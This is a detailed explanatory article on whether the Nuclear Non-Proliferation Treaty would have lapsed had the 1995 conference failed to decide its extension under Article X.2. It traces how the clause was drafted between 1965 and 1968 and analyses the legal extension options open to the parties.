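# Would the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have lapsed if the 1995 conference had failed to decide?

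## The treaty and the decision due in 1995

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. When the treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, its duration was undecided. Article X.2 required the parties to hold a conference after 25 years to decide whether to keep the treaty indefinitely or extend it for a limited time. The article did not specify what would happen if the conference made no decision. Before the conference met in 1995, governments and lawyers disagreed about whether the treaty would expire or stay in force in that case.

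On 11 May 1995 the parties agreed without a vote to extend the treaty indefinitely, as Kimball and Rydell recount in *The NPT in 1995* (2020). As a result, nobody found out what a failure to decide would have meant.

### The wording of Article X.2

The paragraph, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, requires that "a conference shall be convened to decide" whether the treaty will "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended "for an additional fixed period or periods". The decision must be made by "a majority of the Parties to the Treaty", which means more than half of all the states in the treaty, including any that do not attend or vote. In 1995 that was 90 of 178 states.

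The paragraph does not say what happens if no option wins 90 votes at the conference, or if the conference never meets. The drafters could have settled the matter in advance by adding a short statement that the treaty lasts 25 years unless the parties extend it, or that it stays in force until they decide otherwise, but they included neither.

Article X.2 also has smaller gaps, since it does not name anyone to convene the conference or set a deadline for holding it. In *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989), Thomas Graham inferred that the duty to convene fell on the depositary governments (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, which hold the treaty's documents), because they already had that duty for amendment conferences. He also concluded from practice under other arms control treaties that the conference could be held on any date between 5 March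 1995 and 4 March 1996. The parties met on 17 April 1995, six weeks after the anniversary. Practice could fill these gaps, but it offered no precedent for a failed extension conference, because the NPT had never had an extension conference before.

The dispute was already public by 1988. In June 1988 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the UN General Assembly that the NPT "expires in 1995" and proposed a new treaty to replace it. India had never joined the NPT, so it had no vote in 1995. In October the representative of Nigeria, which did have a vote, also spoke of the treaty expiring and warned that some states might see no reason to extend it unless the nuclear powers gave them binding security assurances. Graham, then general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency but writing in a personal capacity, called such references to expiry "casual and incorrect". In his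 view, the treaty would continue after a failed conference until a majority of the parties agreed on something else.

These positions are the lapse reading, that the NPT would have expired without a decision, and the continuation reading, that it would have stayed in force. The treaty's critics were not alone in assuming that it would lapse. George Bunn (1994), who had helped to negotiate the NPT and was the first general counsel of Graham's own agency, wrote that "this important bargain would be lost" if the parties did not extend the treaty in 1995. He was making a case for a long extension and did not argue the legal point in that passage, so the phrase carries little weight as a legal opinion. But it suggests that an informed reader could naturally take Article X.2 to mean that the treaty needed a decision to survive.

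### The bargain

When diplomats negotiated the NPT in the mid-1960s, five states openly had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. American experts expected many more. Bunn recalls estimates that more than ten other countries could build weapons, and the missiles or aircraft to deliver them, within a decade. Graham cites a 1968 US Atomic Energy Commission forecast of as many as 28 nuclear powers. A state might want the bomb mainly because it feared a neighbour would get one first. The treaty addressed that fear by having the neighbours give up the option together.

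Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so only five states qualify. India tested a device in 1974, too late to qualify, and Graham expected that if it ever joined, it would have to do so as a state without nuclear weapons. France and China met the definition but stayed outside the treaty for two decades. Graham listed both as non-parties in 1989; by the time Bunn wrote, all five nuclear-weapon states had joined.

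The states without nuclear weapons gave up the most. Under Article II they may not receive nuclear weapons, make them, or seek help in making them. Under Article III they must also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency audits nuclear plants' records and inventories and sends inspectors to make sure that no government diverts material from power or research into weapons. The checks cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, anywhere on its territory or under its control.

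In return, the nuclear-weapon states promised under Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. All the parties undertook to share peaceful nuclear technology, with safeguards on exports to states without nuclear weapons. In Article VI every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, undertook to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

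The treaty's duties are more precise for states without nuclear weapons than for states with them. Inspectors can check a state's uranium stocks against its records, but Article VI, on disarmament, sets no deadline or target, and no inspector checks compliance with it. In Bunn's summary, the have-nots renounced nuclear weapons while the haves kept theirs "for the time being", a period the treaty did not define. The treaty's duration therefore mattered a great deal to states that were content with most of its terms. Kimball and Rydell write that many developing countries feared an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever. In Bunn's view, the 1995 decision gave the have-nots real bargaining leverage for the first time since they had joined.

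The parties also meet regularly to review how the treaty is working. Article VIII.3 set the first review conference for five years after entry into force and allowed a majority of the parties to call for more at five-year intervals. A review conference has no power over the treaty's duration, and its failure does not put the treaty at legal risk. The latest one closed on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), and the NPT remains in force. The 1995 meeting was also a review conference, but its agenda included the Article X.2 decision, and a deadlock over that decision could have had legal consequences.

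### Withdrawal, amendment and lapse

Discussions of how the NPT might end often fail to distinguish between one state withdrawing, the parties amending the text, and the treaty ending for everyone.

A single state may withdraw under Article X.1 if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are. The drafters borrowed most of this from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground. Bunn and Timerbaev, who both took part in the NPT negotiations, explain in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) that the drafters added the notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons so that the Council could act if a withdrawal threatened the peace.

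Only North Korea has tried to use the withdrawal clause. It gave notice in 1993, took the notice back a day before it would have taken effect, and announced in 2003 that it would complete the withdrawal after the one remaining day. Its stated reasons in 1993 were a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the alleged bias of IAEA inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev judge that neither was the kind of extraordinary event that Article X.1 requires. The Security Council did not act to stop the withdrawal, and its legal effect is still in dispute. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea. The other parties remain bound by the treaty whether or not the withdrawal was valid.

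Article VIII makes the treaty very hard to amend. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can demand a conference to consider it. Approval requires a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors, so each of those states has a veto. A majority that includes those same states must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and it binds only the parties that ratify it.

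No state could veto the decision under Article X.2, and it did not need ratification. According to Graham, this was because the parties had already agreed, when they joined, to let a majority settle the duration, so the conference would be applying the treaty and not changing it. Ninety states could therefore decide the treaty's future for the other 88. Adding the missing default outcome to Article X.2 would have changed the text, so any one of the five nuclear-weapon states could have blocked it.

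A treaty lapses when its term runs out, which ends it for all its parties. No party has to give notice or reasons, and the Security Council has no role. If the NPT had lapsed, a state that had fully complied with it would have been released from its obligations at the same time as its rivals. Withdrawals, even in large numbers, do not have the same effect. The NPT needed 43 ratifications to enter into force (the three depositaries and forty others), but under the general law of treaties, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number required for entry into force. The NPT could have lapsed only if it had a term that could run out, and whether it had one was disputed.

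### The law of treaties

The NPT has no article on how to interpret it or settle disputes about it, so lawyers on both sides had to rely on the general rules for treaties. Most of these are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers how states make, interpret and end treaties.

Under Article 31 of the Convention, an interpreter gives a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and the surrounding provisions, so Article X.2 has to be read with the withdrawal clause that precedes it. The interpreter also takes account of any later agreement among the parties about the meaning, and of how they have since applied the treaty, if their practice shows that they agree. The NPT's English, Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese texts are equally authentic. If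 they diverge and the ordinary methods do not remove the difference, Article 33 requires the interpreter to adopt the meaning that best reconciles them.

Under Article 32, the negotiating record is secondary to the text. An interpreter may consult the negotiators' drafts and statements, and the circumstances in which they worked, to confirm a meaning that the text already yields. The record can determine the meaning only where the text is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Article X.2 is hard to call clear, because it does not say what happens if the conference fails to decide, so both sides had good reason to examine what the negotiators had said. Anyone who still thought the clause clear could treat the record as only a check on that reading.

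Under Article 42 of the Convention, a treaty can end only under its own provisions or the Convention's rules. Article 54 adds that all the parties together may end a treaty at any time. The commentary to the International Law Commission's 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, from which the Convention developed, explains that consent must be unanimous because termination, unlike amendment, deprives every party of all its rights under the treaty. The Convention's other grounds include a material breach and a fundamental change of circumstances, but not a conference's failure to reach a decision. The lapse reading could therefore be correct only if Article X.2 itself had set a term of 25 years.

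The International Law Commission's commentary does not settle whether Article X.2 set a term for the treaty. The Commission called continuance in force "the normal state of things", which favours a treaty's survival in case of doubt. But it also wrote that when a treaty ends under its own clauses is "essentially a question of interpreting and applying the treaty", which leaves room for a clause that sets a term without saying so outright. According to the commentary, many treaties last for a stated number of years. More commonly in modern practice, a treaty has a short initial period and then continues or renews itself, while each party keeps a right to leave. Article X.2 fits neither pattern, since it states no term of years and provides for no automatic continuation.

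The Convention itself did not apply to the NPT. It entered into force on 27 January 1980, and under Article 4 it covers only treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them. States had signed the NPT from 1 July 1968. But Article 4 does not affect rules that bind states independently of the Convention, and much of the Convention wrote down customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. The International Trade Centre's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* treats the whole Convention as a codification of such custom. Graham was more careful, noting that the United States had never joined the Convention but accepted "many of its provisions" as custom. A government that disliked one of the Convention's rules could still have argued that the rule was not custom. It would have been harder to argue that the people who wrote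 Article X.2 did not know the rules, since the Commission had finished its draft two years before the NPT opened for signature.

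## How the duration clause was drafted, 1965 to 1968

Diplomats negotiated the NPT mainly in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee and wrote most of the treaty between them. West Germany and Switzerland, which both objected to a treaty without an end date, had no seats on it. Shaker (1980), a member of Egypt's delegation in Geneva, gives a detailed account of the drafting in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The main source for the private talks between the two chairmen is the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a once-secret internal history that the department released in 2018.

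### The first drafts

Neither superpower wanted an end date. In the American draft of 17 August 1965, the treaty was to "remain in force indefinitely". In the Soviet draft of 24 September, it was to be "of unlimited duration", a phrase from the 1963 test ban treaty. The two governments presented identical drafts on 24 August 1967 and kept the Soviet phrase. All these drafts had a version of the emergency withdrawal clause that became Article X.1, but none offered an easier way to leave.

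Supporters of a permanent treaty argued that a fixed term would encourage states to prepare for its end. Robert Kranich, an American arms control official, made this argument to the Italian diplomat Rinaldo Petrignani in July 1967. According to the memorandum of their meeting, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967), Kranich pointed out that the treaty would ban the manufacture of nuclear weapons but not preparations for it. A party could lawfully run power reactors and stockpile plutonium. An end date would make some parties more likely to prepare, because they could not be sure what others intended. The Americans called this the "eight months pregnant" argument, and Petrignani replied that he had never quite understood it before. The American talking paper for the meeting also warned that a replacement treaty would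 take a long time to negotiate, and that new nuclear powers might emerge if the NPT expired first.

An American background paper of February 1967, quoted in Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, predicted that non-nuclear countries would object to a permanent treaty that set the nuclear powers no deadline for halting the arms race. The American answer was the first review conference, where the other parties could ask the nuclear powers to account for their progress, but several governments wanted more than a discussion.

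### The objections of Italy, West Germany and Switzerland

One objection to a permanent treaty was that nobody could foresee how nuclear technology would develop over a few decades. The Swiss government thought such a commitment was hardly conceivable in a field that was changing so fast. West German officials worried about their industry. In January 1967 the foreign ministry's planning director, Gunther Diehl, told an American official he was concerned that the treaty would make it harder for German firms to keep up with modern technology.

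Bunn explains that Italy and West Germany also relied on the American alliance as a substitute for nuclear weapons of their own, and that this alliance might not last. A permanent treaty could therefore have bound them after they had lost American protection. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) adds that both countries wanted to preserve the possibility of a joint European institution acquiring nuclear weapons. The withdrawal clause partly addressed the worry about losing American protection, since the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, named the dissolution of NATO as an event that could justify leaving the treaty.

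The objection with the widest appeal was that the nuclear powers were accepting no comparable limit. In an aide-mémoire of November 1967, the Swiss government wrote that non-nuclear states could not take responsibility for "tying their hands indefinitely" if disarmament produced no results. It proposed a treaty for a fixed period, with a review conference at the end to decide whether to renew it. The committee received the Swiss note as an official document, but the two chairmen never formally replied.

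### Italy's amendment

Italy was the only one of the three critics with a seat on the committee, and it had tried privately for an easier exit before it proposed one in public. In the summer of 1967, its embassy in Washington offered three formulas, all allowing a party to leave after the five-year review conference. Two required no reason, and the third required the departing state to judge that the treaty's purposes or provisions were not being fulfilled. The Americans refused because they thought an exit at that point would effectively limit the treaty to five years.

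Italy then asked for a longer term. In August its ambassador told Rusk that his government wanted 15 years, subject to renewal, and in September President Saragat suggested 20. On 24 October the Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, formally proposed an amendment in Geneva. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967) records his speech. "It is not the lot of man to pledge eternity," he said, adding that few ordinary treaties had outlived a generation. He argued that a permanent treaty would put future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst as conditions changed, and he preferred a more flexible one of steel. He also warned that some countries might face constitutional difficulties in signing a treaty of unlimited duration.

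Under the amendment, the treaty would last for X years. Caracciolo had left the number blank so that other delegations could give their views, though he thought it should not exceed the usual term of ordinary treaties. A party could leave at the end of the term by giving notice six months beforehand, without having to cite an emergency. The treaty would renew automatically for all the others. In November, Italy reworded the amendment to specify that each new term would be as long as the first.

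Italy distinguished this scheduled exit from emergency withdrawal, which it expected to be dramatic and perhaps to lead to a series of others. It thought a regular opportunity to leave would put steady pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm, since they would know when their partners could next withdraw.

The amendment also set a clear default. The treaty would continue for every party that did not give notice. Continuation did not depend on a conference or a vote, so a deadlocked meeting could not have put the treaty in doubt.

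### How the superpowers reached a compromise

The Americans were more flexible in private than their drafts suggested. On 21 October, three days before Caracciolo's speech, their delegation in Geneva sent Washington two ideas for a decision after 25 years. In one, a conference would decide by majority vote whether the parties had a right to leave. In the other, each party would have that right but would use it only after a conference had discussed the treaty. The delegation expected West Germany and Italy to reject the majority vote, because under it a government could not decide to leave on its own.

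On 24 October, members of the Soviet delegation told the Americans that they personally saw some merit in deciding on extension after a suitably long period. They thought that even then, a state that wanted to leave should have to use the withdrawal clause. On 2 December, William Foster, the chief American negotiator, proposed the version in which each party could leave.

The Soviet reply came in mid-January 1968, a few days before the committee was due to reconvene. According to the U.S. Department of State history, the Soviet delegation proposed the two sentences that are now Article X.2 and removed two American sentences that gave each party an explicit right to leave after the conference. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, objected that a party wishing to leave after 25 years would now depend on either the will of the majority or the existing withdrawal clause. The Soviet co-chairman, Alexei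 Roshchin, answered that the same article should not mention withdrawal twice, and that after 25 years it would not matter how anyone described it.

Fisher did not expect Moscow to change its position within two days. He recommended presenting the Soviet clause while telling the Soviets that the United States was not committed to it. Washington agreed, and Roshchin gave Moscow's consent on the morning of 18 January. The two governments presented the text to the committee that afternoon. Article X.2 went from a private Soviet proposal to a joint draft in a few days, and both sides expected further discussion. Other governments suggested changes, but the wording stayed the same.

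The table summarises the proposals. All of them kept the emergency withdrawal clause, so the last column lists only exits that did not require an emergency.

| Date | Proposed by | Duration | Scheduled exit for a single party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 1965 | United States | Indefinite | None |
| 24 September 1965 | Soviet Union | Unlimited | None |
| 24 August 1967 | Both superpowers | Unlimited | None |
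| 24 October 1967 | Italy | X years, then automatic renewal | On six months' notice before the term ends |
| 2 December 1967 | United States, privately | Conference after 25 years | After the conference |
| 18 January 1968 | Both superpowers | Conference after 25 years decides by majority on indefinite continuation or a further fixed period or periods | None |
| 20 February 1968 | Italy | 25 years, then automatic renewal for equal terms | On six months' notice before each term ends |

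Bunn traces the words "fixed period or periods" to Italy's amendment. In his account, the two superpowers kept the idea of successive terms but replaced the easy exit for individual states with what he calls a form of "group withdrawal", in which the parties could together end the treaty, for instance by choosing a short extension.

The superpowers also dropped the automatic renewal that Italy had proposed along with successive terms. The Swiss note had suggested a definite period followed by a decision on renewal, so a treaty that nobody renewed would presumably have ended. The January text provides for a conference but includes neither automatic renewal nor a stated term. The earlier joint draft had needed no default outcome because it made the treaty permanent, and Italy's amendment had included one. Article X.2 needed a default in case the conference reached no decision, but it did not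 include one.

### Why 25 years

Shaker suggests the figure may have reflected the age of nuclear technology. The nuclear era was barely 25 years old in 1968, and the next 25 years seemed likely to bring at least as much change.

The American record suggests a simpler reason, which is that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept less. Rusk gave this reason when Italy asked for 15 years in August 1967, based on his talks in June with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. The Soviet delegates who spoke informally in October thought any shorter period was not worth considering. The Americans also had reason to accept the figure because their delegation thought it would contain proliferation for as long as anyone could reasonably foresee. In December, Roshchin still worried that other governments would ask for less once they heard the number, but Foster thought the two superpowers could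 hold firm together.

Some governments wanted a term shorter than 25 years. Spain proposed 20, because it thought the interval between the first review conference and the duration conference was too long for a treaty so hard to amend. West Germany reportedly preferred five or ten. Brazil and India objected that the nuclear powers could keep building up their arsenals for 25 years with the treaty's apparent approval. Tanzania feared that developing countries would remain technologically behind for the same period.

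Italy tried again on 20 February 1968. It accepted a 25-year term but restored automatic renewal and exit on six months' notice. Canada replied that the treaty already dealt adequately with withdrawal, and that Italy's version would let states leave without taking part in the conference or explaining themselves to the Security Council. In March the American delegate also criticised a right to leave after 25 years without giving a reason, although his government had privately proposed a right to leave at that point three months earlier. According to Onderco, Rusk sent the Italian foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, an agitated note arguing that Washington had already met all of Italy's demands. Italy eventually voted for the treaty, which did not include its exit clause.

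### What governments said about the clause in 1968

When the United States presented the new text in January, its delegate said the conference would decide "how much longer the treaty should continue". He said the chairmen still thought the case for unlimited duration was strong, but had taken account of members worried about a treaty with no time limit. They also recognised a widespread wish for the treaty to last long enough to support further disarmament measures.

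"How much longer" suggests that the treaty would continue for some time after the conference. It also assumes that the conference would manage to choose a period. The delegate did not explain what would happen if it could not.

Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, wanted firmer assurance. Its delegate, Hussein Khallaf, had supported indefinite duration in March 1967. Graham recounts that on 20 February 1968, at the meeting where Italy presented its revised amendment, Khallaf accepted the new paragraph on two conditions: other states had to support it generally, and it must not "in any way make possible the termination of the treaty" after 25 years. His statement is strong evidence of how Egypt understood the paragraph, but weaker evidence of how others understood it, because the drafters did not write his condition about termination into the article.

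When the US Senate considered the treaty later in 1968, Senator John Sherman Cooper asked whether the United States or the Soviet Union had opposed Article X, and why. The State Department answered that both had originally wanted unlimited duration, and quoted the January statement, including the words "how much longer". Cooper had not asked about a failed conference, and the part of the answer that Graham reproduces does not mention one.

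Foster's descriptions of the clause are hard to reconcile. In a private meeting on 15 December 1967, he told Roshchin that the Americans were not proposing to limit the treaty to 25 years, only to provide for its extension after that. At a hearing on arms control in 1968, he explained why his government would have preferred unlimited duration. "Whenever there is a deadline," he said, nations have an incentive to consider going nuclear as soon as it has passed. The first remark suggests that the treaty would continue beyond its 25th year, but in the second he seems to treat the clause as a deadline of some kind, or at least to expect that governments would.

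### The question of a conference that failed to decide

Shaker writes that the treaty has "an initial duration of twenty-five years" and that the conference apparently had no legal power to end it. But the conference could grant one further fixed period, after which there might be no more extensions. He does not discuss what would happen if the conference could not choose.

In early December 1967, after Foster had presented the American proposal, the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev spoke to two members of the American delegation, Samuel De Palma and Alan Neidle. According to the U.S. Department of State history, he asked whether the treaty would stay in force or lapse if the conference could not decide whether to extend it.

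In a preliminary answer, De Palma and Neidle called the chance of such a failure "hypothetical and remote" and presumed that a conference in difficulty would continue until it made some decision. Their delegation then asked Washington for permission to tell the Soviets more firmly that the treaty would stay in force indefinitely until the conference decided, because the text would specify no fixed duration. The history's account of the duration talks does not record whether Washington agreed or whether the Soviets received this answer.

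The delegation recommended the continuation reading more than 27 years before the conference met. The recommendation came from American officials who were drafting the clause, so it is stronger evidence than a later recollection would be. But it was a proposed reply in a secret telegram, and the other delegations in Geneva had no part in the exchange. It also concerned the American draft of December, which would still have let any party unhappy with a deadlock leave. The January text removed that exit, so a party that wanted to leave after a failed conference would have had to invoke the emergency clause. The delegation's reason still applied, since the January text did not specify a fixed duration either.

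Timerbaev's question shows that both superpowers knew of the gap before they settled the wording. Six weeks after he asked it, his delegation supplied the final text of Article X.2, and neither government added a sentence to answer the question.

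## What the three extension options allowed

Article X.2 allowed the 1995 conference to continue the treaty indefinitely, extend it for one additional fixed period, or extend it for several such periods. As Graham and Shaker both concluded, the conference could not end the treaty immediately. But a majority could choose an end date, and a very early one would have had almost the same effect.

The table shows what each choice would have meant in 2020 and 2045. It uses 25-year terms because the main proposals did, although the article sets no minimum or maximum. The option of several periods has three rows because its meaning was disputed.

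| Choice in 1995 | In 2020 | In 2045 | If the parties later failed to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | In force | In force | No effect, since no decision is due |
| One period | Treaty ends | Already ended | Treaty ends in 2020 |
| Two periods, with no vote between them | Second period begins | Treaty ends | Treaty ends in 2045 |
| Rolling extension, automatic | Next period begins unless a majority stops it | Same again | Treaty continues |
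| Rolling extension, by vote | Next period begins only if a majority approves it | Same again | Treaty ends when the current period does |

### Indefinite extension

Indefinite extension needed the least interpretation. The treaty would have no end date, and the parties would never again have to vote on its duration. Reviews would continue, and parties would keep the right to withdraw in an emergency. According to Bunn, by early 1994 the option's supporters included NATO, the European Union, the Group of Seven and the UN Secretary-General.

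The objection to indefinite extension was mainly that states without nuclear weapons would lose the leverage of threatening to vote no at an extension conference. But Christopher Westdal, Canada's ambassador for disarmament, said in Welsh's *Delegate Perspectives on the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (1995), a collection of interviews, that these states saw indefinite extension as a permanent commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

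Westdal was right that Article VI, on disarmament, would become permanent along with the rest of the treaty. But the duty would be no more precise, and the other parties would lose their one scheduled chance to refuse to continue the treaty. Adolfo Taylhardat, who led Venezuela's delegation for most of the conference, regretted that loss. He told Welsh that the diplomatic effort around the 1995 meeting had shown how much extension conferences mattered, and that there would now be no more of them.

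### One fixed period

Most of the lawyers who wrote about extending the treaty for a single fixed period thought that it would end when the period did. Graham said so outright, and Shaker more cautiously. Their reading follows from Article X.2, which provides for one conference, 25 years after entry into force, and gives that conference the power to extend the treaty. No other article provides for an extension.

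Graham could hold this view and still believe that the treaty would survive a failed conference in 1995, because Article X.2 does not specify how long the treaty lasts. A decision to extend it "for an additional fixed period" would have specified a length. If the parties had chosen 25 years, there would have been far less room to argue about expiry in 2020 than there was in 1995.

The parties could have tried to prolong the treaty before the period ran out, but not by a simple majority. An amendment would have been subject to the vetoes in Article VIII. The parties could also have agreed unanimously to continue the treaty, or negotiated a new one. Any of these routes would have given a few reluctant governments far more influence than they had under Article X.2.

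A short extension would have left little time to save the treaty from lapsing. Some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of mostly developing states that provided most of the opposition to indefinite extension, wanted to use the 1995 decision to obtain a ban on all nuclear tests. Bunn describes their proposal as extending the NPT for only a short time, perhaps two years, if there was no test ban by 1995. A second extension conference would meet in 1997 and extend the treaty further if the nuclear powers had agreed to a ban by then.

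Bunn thought this plan could end the treaty by accident. Article X.2 provides for only one extension conference, so he saw "a strong case" that a second would be illegal. If the 1995 conference ordered only a two-year extension and another meeting, the NPT could therefore end in 1997. Even if the nuclear powers delivered the test ban on time, the other parties might have no lawful way to extend the treaty in return.

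He also worried that during those two years, a state unsure whether the treaty would still restrain its neighbours in 1997 might start planning for its own nuclear weapons. In 1967, Robert Kranich had made much the same argument against any end date, but with a two-year extension the danger would have been immediate.

Graham considered an even shorter extension, of one week. He thought it would be "technically acceptable" under Article X.2 but contrary to its spirit, because it would in effect terminate the treaty, whereas the drafters had written the clause to settle how much longer the treaty would last. His view is sensible for one week, but it doesn't establish how short is too short. A two-year extension meant to put pressure on the nuclear powers would have been harder to dismiss as a disguised termination. The only real safeguard against such an extension was the requirement that 90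 states vote for it.

Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, report that Nigeria preferred a single short extension, although it later sponsored a proposal for repeated 25-year periods. Rauf had been on the Canadian delegation, which campaigned for indefinite extension, and Johnson followed the conference for a group of non-governmental organisations.

### What the plural "periods" could mean

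The third option depended on the plural in Article X.2, which allows an extension for "an additional fixed period or periods". It is not obvious what the plural adds.

Bunn worked on this problem with Charles Van Doren, another former official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They published a study in 1991 and returned to the subject in *Two Options for the 1995 NPT Extension Conference Revisited* (1992). Bunn's 1994 article restates their argument. If the conference had chosen two consecutive 25-year periods, with no conditions and no further meeting, the second would have run from 2020 to 2045. A single 50-year period would have had the same result.

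Consecutive fixed periods of any length, if they all run their course, amount to one longer period. Ten years followed by 15, for example, is the same as 25. If "periods" meant only this, the word would be redundant. Lawyers presume that drafters do not write useless words, so Bunn and Van Doren looked for another meaning in the negotiating record. They found it in the successive terms that the superpowers had borrowed from Italy's amendment. On their reading, the 1995 conference could start a series of periods that the parties could later end collectively.

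The argument from redundancy is good but not conclusive. Drafters often add a plural out of caution, and "or periods" could have been added so that nobody could object if a later meeting divided its decision into stages. The presumption against useless words is also weaker here, because the superpowers settled the clause in a few days and left out something as important as what would happen if the conference made no decision.

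At most, the argument shows that the parties must have some choice to make between one period and the next, without showing what that choice is. The plural "periods" would have as much purpose if each new period needed a majority in favour as it would if each began automatically unless a majority objected. Bunn favoured automatic renewal partly because Italy's amendment had provided for it, but the superpowers left the word "automatically" out of their own text. The record therefore supports successive periods more clearly than it supports automatic renewal.

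Graham reached a similar conclusion about successive periods without relying on redundancy. Even though he otherwise took a strict view of the conference's powers, he thought it could extend the treaty for an unlimited number of successive 25-year periods, provided that the parties met every 25 years "to certify that the Treaty is working well and should be continued". Nugroho Wisnumurti, who represented Indonesia at the United Nations, also called a rolling 25-year extension a legitimate option under the treaty. Lawyers and diplomats who disagreed about what should happen in 1995 could agree that some kind of rolling extension was lawful.

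### Two kinds of rolling extension

Onderco lists three alternatives to indefinite extension: a "green-light" rolling extension, a "red-light" rolling extension and a conditional one. As the labels are ordinarily used, a green-light extension needs a vote before each new period begins, while a red-light extension continues into each new period unless the parties vote to stop it.

Both the red-light and green-light extensions offer 25-year terms and a regular opportunity to end the treaty, but when the parties cannot agree, they differ in whether abstentions and absences help to preserve the treaty or to end it. Suppose that in 2020 there were still 178 parties and that any decision needed 90 votes. Eighty states vote to continue, 40 vote to stop, and 58 abstain or stay away. Under a red-light extension, the treaty continues because only 40 states have voted to stop it. Under a green-light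 extension, the same votes end the treaty because only 80 states have voted to renew it.

A conference can also fail to meet on time. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the NPT review conference from spring 2020 to August 2022. The delay did not affect the treaty's duration because the parties had extended it indefinitely. If the treaty had needed a vote in 2020 to survive, the postponement could have ended it, even if nearly every party wanted it to continue.

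Bunn proposed the red-light version, a series of 25-year extensions, each automatically following the last "unless there is a negative vote". He offered it as a compromise in case indefinite extension did not have a very large majority by early 1995. He feared that a narrow victory might leave the losers angry enough to withdraw from the treaty. The compromise could keep the treaty in force forever while preserving some of the leverage of the states without nuclear weapons. He expected them to look at the nuclear powers' record on disarmament before deciding whether to vote against another extension.

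That leverage would have been real, but threatening to vote for a halt would have been much easier than winning the vote. A halt would have ended the treaty for everyone, including states that relied on it to keep their neighbours from building nuclear weapons. It would also have needed 90 votes, a majority of all the parties, so opponents would have had to persuade many governments that had more to lose from the treaty's end than the nuclear powers did.

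South Africa at first leaned towards the green-light version. In his memo *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* of 27 December 1994, the diplomat Peter Goosen suggested additional fixed periods with a green-light mechanism. The following month, his government gave the other parties a legal analysis of the options, which Nigeria had requested. It then changed its mind. Goosen told Welsh that South Africa, which had given up its own nuclear weapons, concluded that the NPT served its security and that indefinite extension was the best way to keep it.

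Indonesia and its partners proposed a rolling extension at the NPT Review and Extension Conference. The conference's *Final Document Part II* (1995) lists 14 sponsors, including Iran, Malaysia, Nigeria, North Korea and Thailand. Thailand had already told the conference that fixed periods were the best approach to full nuclear disarmament (NPT Review and Extension Conference, 1995).

Accounts of the Indonesian draft differ. According to Rauf and Johnson, the 25-year periods would have followed one another automatically unless a majority of the parties decided otherwise, which would make it a red-light extension. Dhanapala and Rydell (2005), in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, describe 25-year periods with "a review and extension conference at the end of each", which sounds more like a fresh decision each time. Dhanapala was president of the 1995 conference, so his description deserves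 weight. The two accounts are compatible if the conference at the end of each period only gave a majority the chance to vote to stop. On that reading, the draft was close to Bunn's proposal, and a deadlock in 2020 would have left the treaty in force.

Rauf and Johnson add that some governments considered a 25-year rolling extension equivalent to an indefinite one. That was nearly true if renewal was automatic, since the treaty would have continued until a majority acted to end it, but not if renewal required a vote, because the treaty would then have needed a new majority every 25 years to survive.

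The treaty set no default outcome for a deadlock in 1995, and ninety states could not add one without an amendment. But if either kind of rolling extension was lawful, they could have set a default for 2020 and later decisions by choosing how the periods would renew. They might easily have missed this chance. In Graham's own example, the parties had to certify every 25 years that the treaty should continue, but he did not say what would happen if they met and failed to do so.

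### Venezuela's plan and a second extension conference

Venezuela had its own plan. Taylhardat told Welsh that he had seen governments moving towards two extremes, unconditional indefinite extension and a short or conditional extension. He thought the treaty too important to put at risk in this way, so he looked for a moderate position that both sides could accept, which he described as a 25-year fixed period or rolling fixed periods.

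Rauf and Johnson treat Venezuela's plan as distinct from Indonesia's and call it a 25-year "rolled over" extension. It seems to have meant repeating the 1970 arrangement, with another conference after 25 years to decide what came next. Taylhardat's regret over the loss of extension conferences fits that description. But the plans overlapped. Taylhardat said the proposal that non-aligned ministers discussed at Bandung, Indonesia, in late April was in a way Venezuela's own, with minor changes by a group of like-minded states.

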